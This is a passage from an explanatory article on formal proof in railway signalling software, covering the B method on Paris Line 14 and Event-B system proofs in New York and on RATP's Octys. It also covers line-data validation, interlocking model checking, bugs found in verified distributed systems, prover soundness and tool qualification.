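| Integration of B software with other code | Testers still did it |
| Function tests of the complete software on its target | Testers still did them |

Proof can replace integration tests because a B component that uses another must satisfy the other's specification. If *grant* requires a valid section number, developers must prove that every component that calls it supplies one. Airbus, by contrast, kept its integration tests.

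The remaining tests covered the parts not written in B. At Canarsie, for example, raw data from the train's sensors pass through safety-critical software that is not written in B. A proof that the train calculates its position correctly from those data is useless if this software swaps two sensor readings.

The proof also did not cover translation from B to Ada or from Ada to machine code. Aircraft companies address this gap by showing that translation preserves the proved properties. Siemens instead translated the B model twice and ran the result on a specially protected processor, so that a fault in one translation would cause a detectable disagreement between the two.

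People also had to check that the B model matched the written specification. In formal inspections at Roissy, engineers compared the abstract model with the documents. For Canarsie, Dollé describes two rounds of review. An expert first reviewed each developer's model. A validator later checked it against the specification, and the developer showed how the model met each point.

### What RATP found on Line 14

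The best-known claim about Line 14 is that its proved software has never had a bug. Lecomte and colleagues write that nobody detected any after the proof was complete, either during functional validation, integration and on-site testing or in service since October 1998. They work for CLEARSY, which sells support for the B tool.

RATP, the operator, supplemented Matra's proofs with its own validation, which used different methods. Its engineers analysed the specifications, listed the safety properties of each function and built a separate model of the function in a simulation tool. They used the models to choose tests and determine the correct results, then ran the tests on a bench that combined the real equipment with a simulator of the line.

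Boulanger and Gallardo report that RATP built 23 models and ran more than 5,000 tests. It raised 400 criticisms of safety in the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, spread over three versions of three applications. Matra corrected every safety-critical anomaly before releasing the final version.

The two accounts can both be true. RATP worked in parallel with the developers, so it may have found some anomalies before the proof of that version was complete. Others may have been in data or in code outside B. Still others may have been errors in the B specification that the software faithfully implemented, which RATP's independent models could expose but Matra's proofs could not. Boulanger and Gallardo do not divide the 110 anomalies into these groups. Without that breakdown, "no bugs" is safest to read as "no known departure from the formal specification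 once the proof was finished".

RATP's figures deserve more weight than the supplier's slogan, since RATP had promoted B and had nothing to gain by reporting problems with it. The 400 criticisms are the more instructive figure because they concern the text from which engineers wrote the formal specification, and refinement would not have corrected the problems they identified.

The reported service record is good. Boulanger, who had worked on RATP's validation before moving to CERTIFER, writes that the line has run without problem since 1998. Lecomte claims that software developed with Atelier B has run for 25 years without a fatality. That is reassuring, but counting fatalities is a very coarse measure because it misses software faults with less serious effects, such as needless emergency stops.

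### What it cost

Eight years after Line 14, two Siemens engineers, Essamé and Dollé, wrote in *B in Large-Scale Projects* (2006) that building software with B was no more expensive than conventional development. They considered it cheaper over the whole process, from specification to validation and sometimes certification. Pelhate had been more cautious in 2001, estimating that B cost about the same as conventional methods but gave higher quality and safety.

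The order of these judgements makes sense, because Siemens developed its refinement tools after Line 14, and Essamé and Dollé attribute the saving partly to the company's experience with the method. A supplier starting now could buy some of the tools but would lack the experience. Both judgements come from organisations that had invested heavily in B, and neither is based on a trial in which two teams built the same system.

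The Roissy project shows where the work goes. Atelier B gives the following shares of labour:

| Activity | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Abstract model | 55% |
| Concrete model | 24% |
| Finalisation | 8% |
| Project management | 8% |
| Warm-up | 5% |

Proof took 29 per cent of the work on the abstract model and 46 per cent of the work on the concrete model, which together came to about 27 per cent of the project. Questions, answers and analysis of the written specification took another 18 per cent. Developers would do some of that analysis under any method, but with B they must do it before they write the code. Ter Beek and colleagues report that the Siemens team on the Canarsie Line saw fewer errors late in development, when errors cost most to correct.

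Another saving, according to Lecomte, is that B avoids the need for a second programming team. One way to protect against programming errors at SIL 4 is for separate teams to write the same function independently, and the 2011 draft of the standard includes this diverse programming in one of its approved combinations for software architecture. For a supplier that would otherwise have to write everything twice, proof could be worthwhile even if it were expensive.

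The economics also favour companies that sell the same product repeatedly. Lecomte and colleagues report that Siemens and Alstom reuse their B models as much as possible. Alstom's Urbalis 400 train control system, which contains software developed with B, runs on more than 100 metro lines and accounts for a quarter of the world market for radio-based metro control. The supplier of a single, unusual line would have to recover the full cost of its models from one sale.

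### Why B did not spread far beyond railways

B has remained largely a railway method. Ter Beek and colleagues report that its use for software has recently declined in other industries, and they blame the expertise it demands and the cost of proving every obligation. *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) attributes rail's early lead to the difficult experience with SACEM and to large investments by RATP, the national railway SNCF and the transport research institute INRETS. No other industry had a group of customers willing to pay for the tools.

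The method also suits train control better than much other software. Atelier B describes the Roissy process as suitable for procedural, logical software without floating-point numbers. Lecomte and colleagues expect B to scale to larger programs provided they do not run several threads at once. An interlocking or a train protection system can meet these conditions, but flight controls that rely heavily on floating-point arithmetic and car entertainment systems that run dozens of tasks at once cannot.

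*Formal Methods*, a discussion of the obstacles to their industrial use, says that industrial requirements documents are usually either almost non-existent or far too verbose, so engineers have to rewrite them before serious modelling can start. It also says that software practitioners are not used to constructing proofs. RATP could insist on better requirements documents because it was the customer, and it knew from SACEM why they mattered.

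CLEARSY's attempt to move into chip design succeeded technically, but Lecomte and colleagues write that the technology "failed to find its audience". Working with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, CLEARSY used Event-B, a related notation for modelling whole systems, to derive a circuit description from a specification by proved steps. The design passed the product's tests and used about as many gates as one that engineers had produced by hand. But the method required specifying the circuit several tens of times at different levels of detail, one model went through 190 iterations, and the work tied up CLEARSY's best people.

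Standards can also reduce demand for formal methods. Smart card suppliers had used them because the Common Criteria required them from level 5+ upward. Version 3.1 raised the threshold to level 6+, which eliminated part of the market.

Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of selling B that companies adopt formal methods for only three reasons: a standard requires them, a customer requires them, or they make some process about ten times faster. For Line 14, the customer required them. Ferrari and colleagues describe companies' adoption of formal methods as rather limited even in railways, where the standard highly recommends them. Using B means changing how a company develops software from the first specification onward, and few companies will do that just because a standard recommends it. CLEARSY found it easier to sell formal checks of the data that describe a railway line, which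 cut months of manual work to minutes without changing the customer's development process.

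## Why did railways extend proof to whole systems and their data?

A proof that software meets its specification cannot prevent a collision if the specification allows one, or if the software works from a wrong map of the track. Bonvoisin (2016) wrote in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* that safety-critical software could almost be considered mastered, but that this was far from true of whole systems. Railways have therefore also applied proof to the design of entire lines, to the data that describe each line, and to interlockings, which lock switches and clear signals so that trains can pass safely.

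Much of the evidence comes from CLEARSY, which sells the B tool Atelier B and the service of proving whole systems. Accounts from RATP are more independent, although it funded the tool's early development.

### Event-B, with an example

Event-B adapts the B method to whole systems. A model still has data and an invariant, but events replace the operations that a program would call. An event can happen whenever its condition is true. It may represent a calculation, a train moving or a person pressing a button. Engineers prove that every event preserves the invariant, but they do not generate code from the model.

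Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, illustrate the reasoning with a signal that protects a switch. A signaller cancels a train's route, and the signal turns red. The system must not unlock the switch while the train could still run over it, so the invariant is:

*if the front of the train is beyond the signal, the switch is locked.*

Suppose that a train whose driver sees the red signal always stops within 15 seconds and 200 metres. The driver can see the signal from 300 metres away, and sensors detect any train in those 300 metres. If a train is there when the signaller cancels the route, the system waits 20 seconds before unlocking the switch. Otherwise it unlocks the switch at once. The proof has two cases:

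- If the train is more than 300 metres away, the driver sees the red signal on reaching that distance and stops at least 100 metres short of it.
- If the train is closer, the driver sees the red signal immediately and the train stops within 15 seconds, while the switch is still locked. If it stops beyond the signal, a sensor there detects it and the switch stays locked.

The logic is simple, but one of the assumptions is slightly wrong. On a real track, the driver loses sight of the signal just before reaching it, and the sensor beyond the signal starts just after it. If a train is standing between these two points, its driver cannot see the red signal and the sensor cannot detect the train. After 20 seconds the system would unlock the switch, and the driver could set off across it.

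### New York's Flushing Line

CLEARSY used this approach for New York City Transit on the Flushing Line, where Thales was installing radio-based train control. The main property requires each train to have, at every moment, a "protection zone" that contains no unlocked switch or other obstacle and does not overlap another train's zone. The train must also be able to stay inside its zone using only its own brakes. Otherwise, two trains could be in separate zones but moving too fast to avoid colliding.

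The engineers proved that every change to a zone preserves these properties. To do so, they had to assume other properties of the trains, the trackside equipment, the track data and the staff. For example:

- the emergency brakes always deliver a guaranteed minimum force;
- the interlocking never moves a switch in a locked zone;
- the database contains the correct gradients;
- a driver who restarts a failed train manually proceeds by sight to the next signal.

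CLEARSY listed each assumption in plain English, along with the experts who could confirm it and examples of what might happen if it were wrong.

The trains measure distance by counting wheel turns, which gives the wrong distance if a wheel spins. One of the two sensors is therefore on an axle that has brakes but no motor. This assumes that such an axle cannot turn faster than the train is moving, which had seemed too obvious to state. Sabatier and Burdy point out that it can, if it is turning fast on a slippery rail when the train slows sharply. The project treated this as unrealistic and kept the assumption, but experts could examine it now that it was stated.

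Writing the argument formally can expose further gaps. Sabatier (2016), in *Using Formal Proof and B Method at System Level for Industrial Projects*, describes one found only during the formal proof. The calculation of a train's braking distance could be wrong if the train rolled backwards while its motors were still cutting out. Nobody had checked whether the gradients on the real track ruled this out, though they probably did.

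About half of the work on the Flushing Line went into working out the safety argument with the designers, a third into the formal models and proofs, and a sixth into documents and proofreading. Lecomte and colleagues report that a second New York project took half the effort because CLEARSY could reuse its models. CLEARSY's *New York City Metro* (2020) reports that Battelle, the independent safety assessor for both the Flushing and Culver lines, then hired the company to continue the work on the latter. Battelle's decision to pay for the proof is better evidence of its value than CLEARSY's own recommendation.

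The Flushing proof covered the algorithms but not the software code or the interlocking's circuits. It also did not remove the need to estimate failure rates. Sabatier and Burdy explain that if collisions must occur less than once in 10⁹ hours, situations in which any one assumption fails must be at least as rare.

### Octys and a missing limit on delay

RATP had a commercial reason to want a system-level proof. Octys, its radio-based train control system, combines equipment from different suppliers, and RATP wants the option of replacing any part with another company's equivalent. The whole system could be unsafe even if every part met its own requirements. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Comptier, Déharbe, Molinero Perez and colleagues, 2017) notes that responsibility would then probably fall on RATP, as the integrator.

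One of the mechanisms they analysed is a backup for track circuits, the sensors that detect trains in each section of track. A failed track circuit reports its section as occupied, which is safe but delays trains. Octys also tracks trains by calculation, and the interlocking treats a section as free if either the track circuit or this backup reports it free. The interlocking therefore doesn't register a train entering a section until both report the section occupied. The track circuit takes about 200 milliseconds to do this, and the backup takes longer.

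With a long enough delay, the interlocking could lose track of a train. Let *T*max be the longest time it can take to register that a train has entered a section, and *T*min the shortest time it can take to register that a train has left one. Suppose a train of length *L* and speed *v* reaches the boundary between two sections at time *t*:

- the interlocking registers the new section as occupied no later than *t* + *T*max;
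- the rear of the train leaves the old section at *t* + *L*/*v*, so the interlocking registers that section as free no earlier than *t* + *L*/*v* + *T*min.

The first time must not be later than the second, or there could be a moment when the interlocking registers no train in either section. The worst case is the shortest train at the highest speed, which gives the condition:

*T*max − *T*min ≤ minimum train length ÷ maximum speed.

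At 20 metres per second, the limit is 3.75 seconds for a 75-metre train and 0.75 seconds for a 15-metre maintenance vehicle. If the difference in delay were 2 seconds, the system would be safe for the train, but the interlocking might unlock a switch in front of the maintenance vehicle.

The Octys documents did not state this condition. Comptier and colleagues found that the system's actual values satisfied it, so the proof had exposed a missing requirement rather than an existing danger. But because the condition was not written down, a later change to the trains or the communication equipment could have violated it without anyone noticing.

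Another Octys problem arises because a signal turns red both when a train passes it and when a signaller cancels the route. The trackside computer receives each train's position with a delay, so it cannot always determine which has happened. Always ordering the train to brake immediately would stop many trains that had passed the signal normally, but doing nothing could let a train enter a cancelled route. The computer therefore waits before ordering the train to brake. The proof established the longest safe wait, which a supplier needs to know to build the computer.

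To check that the formal models captured the whole argument, the team removed required assumptions and confirmed that the proof then failed. They also read every source document for functions that might contradict the models. But in 2017 the project was still unfinished, and nobody had yet tried to prove that the suppliers' code satisfied the project's assumptions about the software.

### Alstom's Urbalis 400 Zone Controller

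Alstom had already used B to prove that the software of its Zone Controller, the trackside computer that sends trains their movement limits, met its specification. This proof did not show that the algorithms in the specification kept trains apart. The software calculates a protection envelope for each train, a stretch of track that is supposed to contain it, but the B model had no variable for the train's actual position. The model therefore could not express the most important requirement, that the train is always inside its envelope.

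CLEARSY, Alstom and the University of Düsseldorf built an Event-B model that includes the train's real position, the calculated envelope and assumptions about how trains can move. Ter Beek and colleagues, one of whom works for CLEARSY, write that anyone who wants to tune or extend the algorithms safely needs the proved properties. They mention no fault in the existing algorithms, so the clearest benefit was a requirement that Alstom could check future changes against.

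### Checking each line's data

Suppliers sell the same train control software to many cities and adapt it to each line with configuration data, such as gradients, speed limits and the positions of signals. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* points out that suppliers know these data only when they deploy the system. The developers' proofs must therefore assume that the data have certain properties, and someone has to check that each line's data have them.

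Checking by hand usually took more than six months, because engineers had to compare about 100,000 items of data with 1,000 rules while the data kept changing. RATP wrote special programs for its first two systems, but Bonvoisin reports that they proved very difficult to maintain. In formal data validation, engineers instead write each rule once in the mathematical language of B, and a general-purpose tool applies it to the data for any line. Lecomte and colleagues give a rule that amounts to:

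*for every signal s and interlocking i, if s is located in the territory of i, then s is in the list of signals for i.*

Suppose the territory of one interlocking contains signals 11, 12 and 13, but the interlocking's list contains only 11 and 13. The tool reports signal 12, with a message that explains the problem. An engineer can correct the list and run the check again in minutes, although writing the rules takes much longer.

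RATP uses a tool called OVADO to check the data against the safety rules and to confirm that the supplier has correctly converted the data into the form that the software reads. Siemens used ProB, a model checker that can search large sets of data for a counterexample to a rule, because its previous method, which used Atelier B, did not scale well. In a first trial, Siemens deliberately introduced errors into the data and expected ProB to find three. It found four, so at least one was a real error that manual review had missed. One trial cannot establish how many errors ProB will miss.

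The rules can be wrong too. Most fit on one page, but some run to ten. Independent engineers therefore read each rule and test it on faulty data to check that it detects every kind of error it should. Some projects also repeat the checks with a second tool. Even so, neither tool would detect a surveyor's error in measuring a gradient if the value was plausible and the same in every file.

### Model checking an interlocking

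An interlocking must never let a train onto a route that another train is using, or move a switch underneath a train. To check this, engineers model which sections are occupied, how the switches are set, which routes are locked and what the signals show. They also model every possible step, such as a train moving to the next section or a signaller requesting a route. The model checker then tries to find a sequence of steps that violates a property such as:

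*no section of track ever contains two trains.*

The first studies, in the 1990s, mostly checked signalling design rules, such as the rule that two opposing signals are never green together. Researchers only later checked for collisions and derailments directly, which is a stronger test because a set of design rules may be incomplete. Suppliers also developed tools that automatically build the model from the track layout and the table of routes that signalling engineers already use.

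The main obstacle was again the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. A station with 60 sections, each free or occupied, and 20 switches, each set left, set right or moving, has about 4 × 10²⁷ possible states (2⁶⁰ × 3²⁰), even without counting signals and routes. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a study in which two well-known model checkers could handle only small networks.

Induction avoids exploring all these states. As in a B proof, the tool shows that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it. But simple induction can fail even when the interlocking is safe. Suppose an interlocking locks at most one of two conflicting routes in each cycle, depending only on the latest requests, and a route's signal is green if the route was locked in the previous cycle. The property to prove is that the two signals are never green together. Simple induction has to cover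 every state in which the signals are not both green, including one in which both routes are locked and both signals are red. Both signals turn green in the next cycle, so the proof fails, although the real interlocking can never lock both routes at once.

A method called *k*-induction fixes this by assuming that the property has held for *k* consecutive states. With *k* = 2, the second state must result from a cycle, and no cycle leaves both routes locked, so the signals cannot both be green in the third state. The tool also checks the first two states after start-up, which completes the proof.

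Decomposition makes the problem smaller by dividing the station into parts. With five parts of 12 sections and four switches each, every part would have 2¹² × 3⁴ = 331,776 combinations. Engineers can divide the station this way because most properties depend only on nearby equipment. But they must show that the division hides no dangerous behaviour, for example by assuming that a train can arrive from a neighbouring part at any moment.

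### What RATP did after Line 3bis

European procurement rules prevented RATP from requiring its suppliers to use B, and some suppliers used other methods. RATP therefore looked for a way to prove software after a supplier had written it. RATP and the Swedish company Prover Technology developed Prover Certifier, which combines model checking with induction.

RATP first evaluated the tool in 2009 on the interlockings of Line 3bis, alongside traditional testing. Ter Beek and colleagues do not report how many faults each method found, so the trial is weak evidence that proof finds more faults than testing. But RATP was satisfied enough to adopt the tool for interlockings on Lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Thales supplied those interlockings and used the tool to validate them without changing its usual development process.

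From 2010, RATP also carried out such proofs itself to assess train control software for Lines 5 and 13, using a method called PERF. Bonvoisin writes that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs, all missed by the earlier validation, and that RATP could fix them before the software entered service. The first use on a project cost about as much as conventional methods, but re-checking the software after changes was much cheaper. Overall, replacing validation tests with proof reduced the validation workload by roughly 25 per cent.

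These figures are among the most useful available because they come from a customer that had to pay for the work and operate the trains. But RATP also developed PERF and has used it on outside projects, and Bonvoisin does not give the number of bugs or the data behind the 25 per cent.

### The certification of Atelier B

If a prover accepts a false argument, a system-level proof made with it may be worthless. CLEARSY's *T2 certification for Atelier B* (2025) announced in January that the certification company CERTIFER had approved Atelier B for proving software under EN 50128 and for validating system properties under EN 50129. In February, CLEARSY's *A world first* (2025) described the EN 50129 approval as the first certification of a tool for system-level proof at SIL 4. Ter Beek and colleagues date the certification to 2024.

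Class T2 covers tools that support verification. A fault in one can cause engineers to miss a design error, but cannot put an error into the software. The certificate therefore gives an assessor grounds to accept that a proof completed in Atelier B is logically correct, without investigating the prover from the beginning. CERTIFER is a separate company from CLEARSY, although CLEARSY calls it a key partner in turning Atelier B into an industrial product.

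The certificate does not cover any particular railway. CLEARSY has used the approach on metro lines in New York and Paris and to renew the line between Marseille and Ventimiglia. On each project, somebody still has to confirm that the model describes the real system and that the trains, equipment and staff behave as the proof assumes. CERTIFER issued the certificate before CENELEC published the 2026 edition of EN 50129, which updates the requirements for safety-related tools.

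## What can still go wrong in software that has been proved?

A correct proof shows that a mathematical description of a program meets the program's formal specification. The product can still fail if the specification or the description is wrong, if the prover has accepted an invalid proof, or if the program that runs differs from the one the engineers proved. The table follows the order of development, from the requirement to the running computer. Its examples come from a system that must brake a train when the distance left is less than or equal to the braking distance.

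| What goes wrong | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is wrong | The braking formula ignores ice on the rails | Hazard analysis, expert review, trials, reports from service |
| The formal specification does not match the requirement | An engineer writes "shorter than" instead of "no longer than" | Independent review, tests of the specification |
| An assumption about the environment is false | The speed sensor reads low when the wheels slide | System-level analysis, integration tests, monitoring in service |
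| The prover accepts a false statement | A rule that an engineer added fails for negative numbers | Tool qualification, review of rules, an independent checker |
| The compiler changes the program's meaning | A comparison treats −1 as a large positive number | Tests of the object code, checks of each translation |
| The hardware corrupts the data | One changed bit turns a speed of 160 into 32 | Error-detecting codes, redundant computers |

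### Fetzer's argument

Some critics have argued that no amount of checking can make it possible to prove a program correct. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it. A program, in Fetzer's sense, is a causal model of that structure, stored in a computer's memory, that causes a physical machine to act. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

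The article provoked a flood of angry letters. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports how three of the calmer critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, summarised its argument:

1. Program verification is supposed to provide a mathematical guarantee of a program's performance.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which a machine cannot execute, but not for programs, which it can.
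3. People therefore have little to gain and much to lose by seeking one.

Fetzer accepted this summary, provided that the first step described what supporters of verification believed. Some had written as if they did believe it. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare claimed that all the consequences of executing a program could in principle be found from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment", and a reader later pointed out the omission.

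Bevier, Smith and Young rejected the first step of Fetzer's argument. They regarded verification as a physical science that aims to predict accurately what programs will do. If engineers model a computer down to its logic gates, they argued, the remaining gap between the model and the machine is too small to support his conclusion. Two other respondents, Dobson and Randell, thought that supporters had oversold verification and that Fetzer had wrongly treated a proof as the reason a program works. In their view, a proof is only evidence that certain kinds of error are absent.

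Barwise compared verification to the rest of applied mathematics. People can learn about a real thing from a theorem about a model to the extent that the model fits, and they can gather evidence of how well it fits. A bridge designer, for example, calculates with idealised beams and also tests the steel. Computers are easier to model than most physical objects because people designed them and know how they work.

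In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. This reply seems right, but it gives up the claim to certainty. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test it. They test code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations it does not cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test proved code to confirm that its interface is what people intended.

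Testing also has trouble with predictions about the physical world. A motorist can judge from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but if cars behaved like software, Paulson writes, one might drive beautifully but explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Certification has never demanded the certainty that Fetzer showed to be unattainable, so an assessor can accept his argument and still ask how well a particular model fits its machine.

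### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

There is some direct evidence of where proved software fails. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers so that a service can continue when one of them fails. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

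| Where the bugs were | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | A wrong program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could make wrong programs appear verified, and one stopped the prover from running |
| Code connecting the proved program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Servers crashed, hung, lost data or returned wrong results |

A study of verified distributed systems found no bugs in their protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers stay in agreement, although the researchers looked specifically for such bugs and the study took more than eight months. The protocols were the main thing the developers had proved correct. In a sample of 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

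Fonseca and colleagues explain the difference as a kind of redundancy. A mistake in ordinary code can cause a failure by itself, but a mistake in proved code can violate a proved property only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it.

The study is less useful for deciding whether proof is worth its cost. The unverified systems were much larger and had many more features and users, so the researchers warn against comparing bug counts. In a mailing-list post titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the proper comparison is with systems verified by other techniques for the same resources. Nobody had prepared the three prototypes for certification, and a railway supplier would have tested the connecting code much more thoroughly before an assessor saw it.

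### A wrong requirement

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one per flight, and on both flights that sensor gave a false high reading.

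In simplified form, the requirement was to move the nose down whenever the measured angle was too high. An engineer could have proved that the code met this requirement for every possible reading, but the aircraft would have been just as dangerous because the requirement itself was unsafe. This is true however Boeing and its suppliers verified the code, and the accidents are not an example of proved software failing.

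The design also depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding within seconds. Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response contributed to the first crash. The redesigned MCAS has different requirements. It compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

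Formal methods can help here if the model allows for sensor failure. A model checker could then look for a way in which one false reading leads to repeated nose-down commands, and it should find one quickly in the original design. But engineers have to decide, through hazard analysis, to include sensor failures in the model. They also have to predict what people will do. Barwise thought a good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her wishes and her physical abilities, and that modelling a computer was easy by comparison.

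Simulator trials with ordinary crews can expose some of these mistakes before an aircraft enters service. Reports from aircraft in service can expose others, but the first clear warning about MCAS was an accident.

### An unfaithful specification

Even if the requirement is right, its formal version may leave part of it out. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, so a server that receives the same "add one to the counter" message twice must add one only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the check for duplicates, and the program still passed verification.

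IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. They had set out to prove a well-known consistency property, whose definition they believed did not cover duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect protection against duplicates. A reviewer who asks what each technical term includes can settle such a disagreement before the proof begins.

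The other specification bug was a simple mistake in a sample program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that once a post announcing a photo was visible, the photo was visible too, but it tested the post instead of the photo. Since the check ran only when the post was visible, it could never fail.

Engineers can test a specification by deliberately breaking the code and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification does not cover the behavior they broke. For example, replacing the autopilot's speed limiter with a function that always returned zero would have exposed the gap in the limiter's original requirement.

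Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random, by altering conditions, blocking updates to data and removing statements. They ran it on three functions in IronFleet. It took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to disable the check for duplicates without verification detecting it. The method can therefore be slow unless someone directs it to the functions that matter.

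A quicker check is to try to prove something absurd from the specification. The researchers proved that IronFleet's specification, combined with that of a simple counter, allowed one "add one" request to take the counter to any value. A reader can see that this is wrong without understanding the code. The researchers suggest that someone who did not write the specification should write such checks, since whoever wrote it is likely to overlook the same thing twice.

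### A false assumption

Most of the bugs in the study came from mistaken beliefs about what surrounded the proved code. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a complete request, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Chapar's developers assumed that the network never lost or repeated messages, but sent them by a method that allows both.

Another fault in Verdi could destroy data. After every 1,000 events, the server saved a complete copy of its data to disk. It erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps left it with neither. The proof did not cover this code, and a test would have found the fault only if it interrupted the server between those steps.

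One crash did occur in code that a tool had generated from the proved program. When a server rejoined the group after a failure, another server listed the requests the first had missed. The function that made the list called itself once for each request and used a little more stack memory each time. With more than 500,000 missed requests, the memory ran out. The list would have been correct, but nobody had proved that there was enough memory to make it. Paulson writes that the evidence suggests people do not find bugs in verified code. This case shows that the claim can be relied on only for the properties that somebody has verified. Airbus's separate analysis of stack use is meant to catch this kind of failure.

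The connecting code in such systems is usually only a few hundred lines long, so it is practical to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that repeat and reorder messages, interrupt disk writes and simulate operating system errors. Together with their checks on specifications and tools, these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs, including every bug in the connecting code except the one that exhausted the stack. But they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests would probably find a smaller share in a new system.

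Some of a proof's assumptions can become false years after the tests. Railway system proofs make their assumptions explicit, so engineers can watch for changes that would violate them. On Octys, for example, a monitor could record communication delays in service and warn engineers well before the variation in those delays reached the safe limit.

NASA uses a tool called Copilot to write such monitors for experimental vehicles, including drones. An engineer describes the condition in a specialised language, and Copilot generates C code that calls a chosen function when the condition occurs (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*). A monitor is useful only if there is still time to respond when it detects the condition, and someone has to verify the monitor's software too.

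### Provers and added rules

Many code verification tools rely on an automatic prover called an SMT solver. To prove that a function never exceeds a limit, the tool uses the solver to search for inputs that would make it do so. If the solver reports that none exist, the tool reports a proof. A solver that misses such an input can therefore cause the tool to report a proof of something false.

Researchers test solvers with problems whose answers they know in advance. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes a method that begins with two easy problems, such as finding an *x* greater than 0 and 1, and a *y* less than 0 and 1. The tester adds a new variable, *z* = *x* + *y*, and rewrites some of the conditions:

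*x > 0, z − y > 1, z − x < 0 and y < 1.*

The new problem looks different but must still have a solution, such as *x* = 2, *y* = −1 and *z* = 1. If the solver reports no solution, it is unsound.

People can also make a sound prover accept false statements by adding rules to it. Lecomte and colleagues report that developers added 3,000 mathematical rules to help complete the proofs for a typical train protection program written in B. Suppose one of them was:

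*if a ≤ b, then a × c ≤ b × c.*

The rule that *a* ≤ *b* implies *ca* ≤ *cb* is true if *c* is positive, but if *c* is −1, it leads from 2 ≤ 3 to the false conclusion that −2 ≤ −3. Braking calculations represent downhill gradients as negative numbers, so such a rule could allow a false proof about braking downhill, where a train needs the most room to stop.

Atelier B proved 85 per cent of the 3,000 rules automatically, and people proved the other 450 or so by hand. The tool also supports a review of the added rules and produces a report for the safety case. An assessor with limited time should start with the rules proved by hand, because each may support many proofs throughout the program.

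The tool faults in the distributed systems study were more ordinary. IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could crash as soon as it started. When it did, the verifier reported that there were no errors, and then that the prover had died. The build program read only the first message and reported success. It would have reported success even for a program that asserted a contradiction. Engineers can guard against this by regularly giving the full set of tools something false to prove and checking that the proof fails.

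Random testing has found faults in established verifiers too. Donaldson reports that researchers used Csmith, a generator of random C programs, to find fifty bugs in Frama-C, the platform that Airbus and Dassault use for some of their proofs. The developers fixed the bugs, but it is unclear from the total how many could have led to a false proof. Frama-C also exposed errors in Csmith, which had generated some programs with no defined meaning in C.

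Donaldson and others also tested commercial tools that check whether a hardware design is equivalent to a C program. Their generator produced complicated designs that were equivalent by construction to very simple ones. When a checker wrongly reported a difference, its explanation often included an incorrect value for the design's output. The researchers then used the same checker to try to prove that the design produced that value, and sometimes the checker proved this false claim. Companies rely on these checkers when they approve chips for manufacture. The suppliers have since fixed the faults.

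Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. A good argument for this view is that a false proof does harm only if the program is also wrong in the part the proof was supposed to cover. This is less reassuring when engineers have dropped the tests of that part.

### Tool qualification

Standards deal with faulty tools by demanding evidence in proportion to the harm they could do. In aviation, a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output in another way. DO-178C sets a tool qualification level (TQL), and its companion DO-330 sets out the evidence for each level, with TQL-1 the most demanding:

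| Software level | Tool could put an error into the software | Tool could miss an error, and its result also justifies dropping other work | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator for level A software needs tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) if nobody verifies the code it produces. A prover that only checks code usually needs TQL-5, which mainly means showing that it meets its users' requirements. If the applicant also uses the prover's results to drop another activity, a prover for level A or B software needs TQL-4, which requires more evidence about how its developers built it.

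Railway standards divide software tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor for requirements, produces nothing that can end up in the executable software. A T2 tool can hide an error in the software but cannot create one. Atelier B is certified in this class. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can become part of the software. The supplier must justify its choice of T2 and T3 tools, and for T3 tools must also provide evidence that the output is correct or that other measures would detect a fault in it. One compiler for safety-critical applications, a T3 tool for software up to SIL 4, was itself developed in B. It has more than 300,000 lines of generated Ada and was the largest program developed in B that Lecomte and colleagues knew of.

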